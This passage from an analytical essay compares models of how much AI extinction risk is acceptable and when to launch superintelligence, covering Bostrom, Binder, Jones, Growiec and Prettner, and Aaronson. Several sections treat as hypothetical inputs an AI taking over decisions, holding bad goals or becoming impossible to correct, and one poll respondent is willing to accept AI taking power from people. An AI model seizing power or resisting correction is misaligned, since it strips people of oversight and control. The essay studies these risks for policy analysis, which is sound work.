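His question gets people to talk about actions, but it treats prevention as all or nothing. In the developer's example, even a halt that holds leaves a 2% risk. One person might call a policy sufficient if it reduces the risk to 10%, while another insists on 0.1%, so they would answer differently even if they agreed completely about AI. The question also doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, though in the example, one company's decision not to build has a very different effect from a worldwide halt.

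Estimating the risk separately for each policy answers much of both objections. Suppose two people each have a p(doom) of 50%. The first thinks the risk is 50% whatever governments do. The second thinks it is 90% if the race continues and 10% if governments stop it, and that governments are equally likely to do either. Their separate estimates show that only the second has a reason to support a halt, which their shared p(doom) doesn't reveal.

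These numbers are still guesses. Yudkowsky advised in 2008 against turning vague impressions into precise-looking probabilities, and dividing one guess into several doesn't make any of them more precise. They can still support a choice if the difference between the policies is larger than the disagreement among the people estimating. *AI 2040* gives its authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover, which range from 10% to 55% in a race and from 70% to 81% under a verified slowdown. They all helped write the proposal, so it's not surprising that they agree about which is better. But someone who trusted them could choose between those two plans without knowing whose estimate for the race was right.

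## Models of when to launch that count years of life or chances of survival

A government that delays advanced AI still has to decide when the delay should end. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but people die in the meantime and other dangers continue. Two published models describe this trade-off in almost the same way, but their recommended launch dates are decades apart. One measures outcomes by years of life, and the other by humanity's chance of survival.

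The first model is in Bostrom's February 2026 paper comparing humanity to a heart patient. The model counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is called a *person-affecting* view. On an *impersonal* view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, extinction is far worse because it also prevents every later generation. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

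### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

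(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This is the decision rule from earlier sections, with value measured in years of life. The surviving world with AI is worth 35 times as much as the world without it (1,400 ÷ 40). The baseline risk needs no separate term because the 40 years already account for every way of dying.

The general version of the cut-off is

highest risk worth taking = 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

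Here m0 is the hazard rate before the launch, a person's probability of dying per year. If it stays constant, an average of 40 remaining years means an m0 of 1/40, or 0.025. The hazard rate after a successful launch is m1, which is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If life also became twice as good, the cut-off would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If medicine added only 20 years and life got no better, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

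### When waiting stops paying

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next assumes that the risk starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r, reaching p0 × e^(−rt) after t years. He then looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

We can find that date by asking what one more year of waiting does when the risk stands at p. We measure each effect as a share of the 1,400 years at stake:

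- The launch becomes safer by r × p.
- A person gains the year she lives before the launch, which is worth m1, or one year in 1,400.
- She may die during the year, with probability m0, and so lose the 1 − p chance of a long life that she would have had by launching now.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as r × p + m1 is greater than m0 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (r + m0)

This is the stopping level, the risk at which further waiting stops paying. (The reasoning is exact for very short waits and approximate for a whole year.) In his Appendix A, Bostrom gives the best waiting time as

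t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1))

That is how long the risk takes to fall from p0 to the stopping level, so the two results agree.

With an r of 0.1, the stopping level is about 19%. The table shows how the balance changes around it.

| Risk at present | Gain from waiting a year | Cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 19.4% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
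| 10% | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |

Someone who starts from a 50% risk should therefore wait about 9.5 years, and someone who starts from 10% should launch at once. At 50%, waiting raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch.

In Bostrom's model, the best time to wait before launching depends as much on the speed of safety research as on the starting risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% each year (a continuous rate, r, of 0.105), he calculates that the best wait is 9.4 years.

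| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

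The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon brings the risk down to the stopping level. If the risk doesn't fall at all, r is zero and the stopping level becomes 1 − m1 ÷ m0, which is again 97%. The famous cut-off therefore applies when waiting doesn't make the launch any safer.

Changing the 1,400 years to a million raises the stopping level only from 19.4% to 20%, because a person who waits also improves her chance of getting the million years. The formula therefore doesn't support the view of one reader, who called the 1,400 years arbitrary and thought that a million would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in almost every case.

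The constant 2.5% hazard rate matters more, and it probably makes short waits look more harmful than they are. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. This lower rate is consistent with an average of 40 years left to live, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If this year's actual death rate replaces the 2.5%, the stopping level is between 6% and 7%, so a 10% risk would justify waiting a few years instead of launching at once. The level would rise again as the people alive today grew older.

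### Discounting and better lives

So far the model gives a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as a year of life starting next year. Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn, and the table shows their effect when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| What the model counts | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
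| Also with life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with diminishing returns to longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens these waits by only about two years, but it greatly changes the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life 1.8 times as valuable instead of 35 times, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. So someone who starts from a 50% risk and expects no safety progress should never launch.

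A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life would be infinitely good, the best wait is still about three and a half years, given a 3% discount rate and a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year. Only the chance of reaching that life then matters, and for those years safety research improves the chance faster than death and discounting reduce the value of what follows.

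Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, though the plain model implies they should be indifferent to it. Bostrom's last refinement therefore uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose their value, which lengthens the waits again.

### People with different chances of dying

An average hides large differences between people. With individual hazard rates, an r of 0.1 and no discounting, the stopping formula implies that a patient with a 10% chance of dying this year should favor a launch at any risk up to about 50%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would provide, so her stopping level is zero. She has no reason to accept any risk this year if a launch next year would be safer, although this changes as she ages.

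Many theories of social policy give extra weight to the worst-off. Bostrom considers this a reason to launch earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left to wait. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

He also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. On this view, the young have the most to lose from an early launch and deserve priority, so the best launch date moves later. He rejects this view because the low value people put on extreme old age probably reflects illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In one study, more than two thirds of hospitalized patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

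### A pause after the system exists

Steady safety progress is also unrealistic. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until the system is ready and a deliberate pause before people use it widely. He expects very fast safety progress for the first weeks or months of the pause, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown.

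The stopping formula explains why this favors short pauses. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year, then 25%, then 5%. The simple model's stopping levels for those rates are 2%, 8% and 32%. Suppose the finished system carries a 20% risk and the fastest period lasts four months. The risk is about 13% at the end of those months and about 10% after another year. It stays above the stopping level throughout this time, so the developer should wait. When progress slows to 5% a year, the stopping level jumps to 32%, which is above the remaining risk, so the developer should launch immediately.

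For many combinations of risk and progress, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years. It is often best to speed up the work before the pause, if the decision-maker can, because research on the finished system reduces the risk faster than earlier research does. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice requires a developer who can stop at the last moment, and he admits that companies currently lead each other by only a few months.

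Tests can make the pause more useful. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test at the very start would reduce the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to about 80%. The best launch date then depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. It usually falls within a year or two, but later for systems that keep failing.

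### Counting humanity's survival instead

Bostrom cites earlier work, including a model Binder published in 2021 for finding the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. In the model, humanity faces a probability h of extinction each year before the launch, which is the state risk described earlier. The launch is a transition risk. If it succeeds, humanity is safe for good and achieves its full potential, and if it fails, humanity dies out. As with the baseline risk, individual deaths from disease and old age don't count.

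Waiting a year makes the launch safer by r × p. It also costs h × (1 − p), the chance that humanity dies out during a year in which a launch would have succeeded. These are equal when

p = h ÷ (r + h)

We get the same formula from the person-affecting model by replacing m0 with h and setting m1 to zero. With a baseline of 0.1% a year and r = 0.1, the stopping level is about 1%. The table applies both rules to the same starting risks.

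| Starting risk | Wait that gives living people the most years | Risk at launch | Wait that gives humanity the best chance | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | 23 years | 1% |
| 20% | 3 to 4 months | 19% | 30 years | 1% |
| 50% | 9.5 years | 19% | 39 years | 1% |

Both columns use the same estimates of AI risk and safety progress. The waits differ because a year's delay exposes a person to a 2.5% chance of death and humanity to a 0.1% chance of extinction. At these rates, a person has 40 years left on average and humanity has 1,000. The comparison with a dying heart patient fits a person much better than it fits humanity.

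With a 10% starting risk, launching immediately gives humanity a 90% chance of survival, and waiting 23 years raises this to about 97%. In the person-affecting model, the same wait reduces the expected remaining life of people alive today from 1,260 years to about 800, because 44% of them die before the launch. Better forecasts of AI risk wouldn't settle whether the higher chance of survival outweighs the lost years of life.

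The baseline also matters much more in the survival model. Subtracting AI risk from the superforecasters' total gave a baseline of about 0.008% a year. That figure is shaky, but using it would lower the stopping level to 0.08% and lengthen the wait from 23 years to 48. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would launch at about 9% if it cared only about its own survival. So even actors who think in terms of survival may launch too early for humanity as a whole.

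If the launch never becomes safer, launching is the best choice in the survival model at any risk short of certain extinction. Even a 1% chance of permanent safety is better than a constant baseline risk, which eventually ends in extinction. This conclusion depends on a successful launch ending all other dangers. If those dangers continued unchanged, a launch wouldn't improve humanity's chances, and the best policy would be to wait as long as the launch risk kept falling.

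### Leaving out future people

Many critics think that choosing a person-affecting view decides the result before the calculation starts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom is surprised to find this view in a paper by this author, who once wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He calls the sentence that postpones the impersonal view a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets the author encourage haste and still say that he was only exploring one perspective. He worries about what happens if policymakers take the results literally.

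A reader on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, all things considered. He thinks that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers normally work out the implications of each part separately. He also argued that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everybody alive is happy.

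The critic is right that these are different, and the difference matters even to people who care only a little about the future. Another reader tried a version in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 50% starting risk and an r of 0.1, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, which lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 7%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so a modest concern for future people is enough to delay the launch by a decade.

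People disagree about how much the public cares about future generations. One participant in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Others pointed to nuclear waste rules that account for effects centuries ahead. Haggstrom thinks most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a real chance that AI kills everyone. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody launches superintelligence, and objects that the paper never mentions consent. On the forum, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis can inform a patient's choice without settling who should make it.

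### Who gains and who dies

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die in the launch. One reader used this to compare two launches. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for another 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both, and hardly anyone would agree to the second. But the first is worse if future generations count at all, because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

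The paper's author replied that the 97% figure shows only the risk up to which a launch increases life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not how much risk is acceptable. The simple model ignores diminishing returns and the distribution of gains. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. The paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

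This deals with the 97% but only partly answers the objection, because launching at a high risk can also be optimal in the timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32%. In terms of average life expectancy, that is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live much longer.

Other readers doubted that everybody would share in the longer lives. Suppose that only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk up to 77%. But nine people in ten would face the danger and gain no extra years. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a future in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

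### Assumptions about medicine and safety

The paper may overstate what people lose by waiting if medicine can advance without superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough against aging is in the next few decades. Bostrom does calculate the effect of such a breakthrough. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live until then.

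Even a smaller improvement in life expectancy without superintelligence, from 40 more years to 100, would lower the stopping level from 19% to 8%, and a 50% starting risk would then justify waiting about 18 years. Some readers suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. The paper's author agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but pointed out that almost nobody signs up for cryonics and that progress against aging has been slow.

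As long as the risk keeps falling, a model that counts only the people alive at the time won't postpone the launch forever, as another reader feared it would. The rule sets a level of risk to reach, and each year of progress brings it closer, so a recommended delay of three years doesn't become three more every time someone runs the model. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for a delay to become endless. The people with influence over the launch might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and after those decades others like them would have taken their place.

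The rate of safety progress is the hardest number to defend. The models assume that risk falls as time passes, but actual progress depends on whether researchers have suitable systems to study and whether a pause holds. Nobody has measured this rate, and people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because of it. For example, two people may both put the risk at 50% today. In the undiscounted model, the one who thinks research reduces the risk by 1% a year should launch now, while the one who thinks research reduces it by 10% a year should wait more than nine years, until the risk is 19%.

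## How much risk economic models and individuals accept

The launch models mostly compare how long people live or whether humanity survives. Advanced AI could also make people much richer, and economists have calculated how much extinction risk that extra wealth would justify. Their answers range from almost none to any risk short of certain extinction. Much of the difference comes from how quickly they assume extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

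### What extra wealth is worth

An extra $1,000 a year improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that turns what a person consumes in a year into a number for how good that year is. A common one is

u(c) = k + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, and the curvature γ (gamma) determines how fast extra consumption loses value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant k sets how much better life is than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes k + ln c, called logarithmic utility.

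With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility is *bounded*, meaning it never exceeds k.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) chooses k to match what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. These payments imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's utility is 6, which makes k equal to 6 for logarithmic utility and 7 when γ is 2.

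With logarithmic utility, making people 55 times richer raises utility from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises it only from 6 to 7, a 17% improvement. By the basic decision rule, if there is no risk without AI, that improvement justifies a risk of at most 14%.

### Growth bought with risk

In the first of Jones's two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. An imaginary planner who wants the best for everyone decides how many years to continue. Another year is worthwhile as long as

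10% > 1% × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

With logarithmic utility, that value is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, or when consumption is about 55 times today's level. If consumption grows 10% a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

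When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption. This multiple reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth five times consumption. It is already worth six times consumption, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

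The second model is closer to the choice in this report. Launching AI carries a single risk of extinction, and afterwards consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. When γ is 2, the total value of the future is

7 ÷ d − 1 ÷ (d + g)

where g is the growth rate and d is the rate at which later years lose weight. Jones sets d at 2%, half of it for discounting and half for people's yearly chance of dying. The future is then worth 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325 without AI and 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12 = 342 with it. The surviving world with AI is 5.1% better, which justifies a risk of up to 4.9%.

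If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. In this case, the rate d falls to 1.5% and the future with AI is worth 458. Longer life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does, because it adds good years instead of making each year slightly better. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case. Its last two columns assume that AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

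| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The figures for a lower death rate assume that people will never achieve that rate without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate 50 years from now, the 29% falls to about 20%.

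In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk only if AI doesn't extend life. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The planner accepts more risk in the second case because longer lives benefit every later generation and, since the birth rate in the model doesn't change, the population also grows faster forever.

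Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and on their view all the acceptable risks should be lower.

### When the planner refuses almost any risk

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion. They split p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over the important decisions (p2), that its goals are wrong from the start (p3), and that it begins with good goals but can't be corrected when they later turn out to be harmful (p4). Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Together they give

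p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If the chances that transformative AI arrives, takes over, has bad goals and is impossible to correct are each 50%, p(doom) is 19%. It is also about 20% if AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of being impossible to correct. But if transformative AI does arrive, the risk is 37.5% in the first case and still about 20% in the second, so the two cases can call for different decisions.

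Growiec and Prettner know of no expert who has been asked for these four probabilities. They choose values that reproduce well-known p(doom) estimates, and warn readers not to attribute those values to the people who gave the estimates. Carlsmith's six premises partly overlap with the four probabilities, but they only cover the period to 2070 and don't separate early failures from late ones.

The calculation of acceptable risk doesn't use these invented values. It compares a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over and consumption grows by perhaps 30%. Growiec and Prettner think growth that fast requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. If people could stay in charge and still get much faster growth, the case for accepting a takeover would be weaker.

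These are the highest acceptable risks of immediate extinction with 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year:

| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a utility curvature (γ) of 1.5, because most studies of how people make choices about money find a value above 1. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never build transformative AI. The planner would accept large risks only if utility were unbounded, which requires a γ of 1 or less.

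### Why the economists disagree

Curvature can't explain why the limit is lower here (0.28%) than in Jones's model (4.9%). The curvature here is 1.5, compared with 2 in Jones's model, and lower curvature should make the planner more willing to take risks.

Most of the difference comes from the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so an average American's consumption would have to fall to around a dollar a year before life stopped being worth living. When γ is 1.5, today's utility is then already 99.5% of the maximum. Even infinite wealth could therefore improve life by less than half a percent, and ordinary growth would deliver some of that improvement anyway.

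The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at the $40,000 that Jones uses for yearly consumption. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, based on what Americans actually pay for safety. If we use that value and leave the rest of Growiec and Prettner's calculation unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

The 0.28% figure is therefore too low to use as a limit, unless what people pay for their own safety greatly understates how bad extinction would be. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to think it does so somewhat. Humanity can recover from individual deaths because survivors have children, so people may reasonably accept a higher risk to themselves than to the species. But nobody has measured how much lower the limit for extinction should be. Even a 16% limit would rule out building advanced AI for someone who puts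 the extinction risk at 25% or 50%, unless AI also made people live much longer.

The two papers also treat the possibility of a lower death rate differently. Growiec and Prettner agree that it would favor building advanced AI, but they leave it out of their main results and argue that AI might also increase the danger from engineered diseases or nuclear war.

### Paying to make AI safer

A planner who can't stop AI can still pay to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares this spending with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade.

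U.S. government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending eliminated the risk. This calculation counts only people already alive.

Jones's model also includes an estimate of how well spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across many simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages above 8% of GDP a year, and in most of them it is at least 1%.

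These recommendations look too high, at least in the draft of March 2025. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to almost 1.6 years of GDP. The same draft values eliminating the whole 1% risk at only 1.2 years of GDP, and on its assumptions the spending would remove just a third of that risk. At that valuation, removing a third of the risk is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, or 4% of GDP a year for ten years, which is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety now.

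Growiec and Prettner calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk completely. With logarithmic utility, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. That sacrifice is more plausible in an economy growing by 30% a year, because people would return to today's level of consumption after about seven years. The figure depends less on the disputed value of life, since Jones's value would lower it only to about 80%. But nobody knows how to remove the risk completely, so the figure doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail.

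### Limits that individuals have stated

Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge.

Some readers took Aaronson's 2% limit as his estimate of the danger from AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the probability was "merely" 2%, although, as Aaronson points out, he had never said that. A limit reflects how much someone values the reward, not how dangerous they think the attempt is. A person with a 2% limit should go ahead if she estimates the risk at 1% and refuse if she estimates it at 10%. If there is no extinction risk without AI, a 2% limit implies that she thinks the answers would make the surviving world about 2% better.

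The confusion was understandable because Aaronson's estimate of the danger, which he worked out in reply, is also about 2%. But he thinks AI might save humanity as well as answer great questions, so this estimate doesn't put him on the borderline. He favors continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

Few other people have stated a limit. An informal online poll of effective altruists asked for the lowest p(doom) at which developing artificial general intelligence becomes unacceptable. The median was 1%, but at most seven people answered. The organizer answered 80%, mostly because he expected that even an AI that took power from people would probably help them end poverty and aging. He was mostly accepting a risk of AI taking power, rather than of everyone dying.

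No representative survey seems to have measured how much extinction risk the public would accept. Polls on whether AI is developing too fast don't measure this, since people can want a slowdown either because they accept very little risk or because they think the risk is very high.

### Betting everything more than once

Scott Alexander agrees with Aaronson that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI. But in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* he argues that people should treat a technology that could kill everyone differently from other good bets.

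The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of her money a gambler should stake on a favorable bet she can repeat. Suppose she has a 75% chance of doubling her stake and a 25% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but after ten bets there is a 94% chance that she has nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, she stakes half of what she has each time, so she can always keep betting after a loss.

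Alexander expects that if a society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, some people will die in accidents and everyone else will live in safety and abundance. If the technologies are instead like AI, and a single failure kills everyone, the same odds give the society a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

Some of his readers objected to the odds, pointing out that with a 1% risk each time, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving all ten. Others argued that AI research consists of many small bets, so people can take one step, see how it goes, then decide on the next. This is a good reason to proceed in steps as long as people can recover from a failure. It doesn't help with a step that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. One reader thought that refusing a technology completely is also a bet of everything,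 which makes sense only for someone certain the technology would be as bad as its critics say. Another suggested that humanity may need AI to survive other dangers.

A more technical objection is that following the Kelly criterion is itself a way of maximizing expected utility, for a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. She avoids any chance of losing everything because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jones's planner also has logarithmic utility but accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, because the planner gives death a utility of zero. The Kelly criterion therefore rules out gambling with extinction only if extinction is infinitely bad.

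Repeating the bet still matters, but how much depends on the curvature of the utility function. When γ is 2 and today's utility is 6 out of a possible 7, each success leaves less to gain from the next bet. If wealth is the only reward and every bet must be worth its risk, the combined risk of any number of bets can't exceed about 14%. With logarithmic utility there is always more to gain, so a planner could keep accepting bets that are worth their risk until extinction was almost certain. Alexander's warning applies most strongly to people who think extra wealth is always worth a large risk.

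### Accepting a risk for everyone

These models assume a planner who chooses for all of humanity and wants what is best for it. As Growiec and Prettner point out, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide instead, and their careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks. They may also feel that rivals leave them no choice.

If any developer can go ahead without the others, the outcome depends on the least cautious one. For example, if each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of judging the risk acceptable, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them builds advanced AI, even though on average nine of the ten would refuse.

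One critic of the online poll thought it was wrong to ask for an acceptable p(doom). He said the question amounts to asking what share of the world's population someone is willing to kill on average, and that no benefit gives a person the right to gamble with everyone's lives on their own judgment. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths. The organizer replied by asking about the billions of people who might die without AI, and whether a United Nations vote would make the risk acceptable.

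A vote would answer part of the objection, since nobody would be deciding alone. But a majority could vote to risk the lives of people who had refused, and later generations couldn't vote at all. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid this but would give each person a veto, and nobody applies that standard to existing dangers. For example, people who object to nuclear weapons still live with the risk of nuclear war. That risk should be reduced, and it doesn't justify adding another without asking the people who would bear it.

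Consent would also be hard to get because some people have more to gain than others. In Jones's models, people who consume little should accept more risk than those who consume a lot, because extra consumption improves their lives more. For example, when γ is 2, a person living on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times her own yearly consumption, while the average American values it at six times his.

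In the first model, with a 2% annual risk, using the AI is worthwhile only for people who value a year of life at less than five times their consumption, so she would want to use it but the average American would not. Her choice makes sense only if she receives a share of the growth. The model assumes she will, but no developer has guaranteed it. By the same reasoning, the rich people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious, because they have the least to gain from more wealth and as much to lose as anyone else.

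## Whether these probabilities should guide public policy

A democratic government that bans or limits AI development owes its citizens a reason, while a company can act on a guess about extinction without explaining it to anyone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the best-known case against using p(doom) to justify such policies. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't object to using these forecasts in research or private decisions. But they know of only three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right, and they think all three fail for AI.

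### Counting, calculating and judging

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting the accidents of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor guess that different reasonable choices of "similar" might change the result by 20%. People have suggested comparing extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. But the main unknowns are whether anybody will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and we can't learn either from these comparisons.

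Astronomers can calculate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI also depends on research and government, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

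The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

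Defenders of forecasting reply that governments already must plan for events with no good comparison, such as a war that turns nuclear, and that a probability can summarize scattered news better than prose can. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, newspapers printed confident predictions that Russia wouldn't invade.

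This is good evidence that probability estimates can reflect the relevant facts when such facts exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, but object that forecasters have little evidence about AI extinction to draw on. The 2023 project on cruxes gives them some support, because answering even its most promising question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

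### Can a track record vouch for a forecaster?

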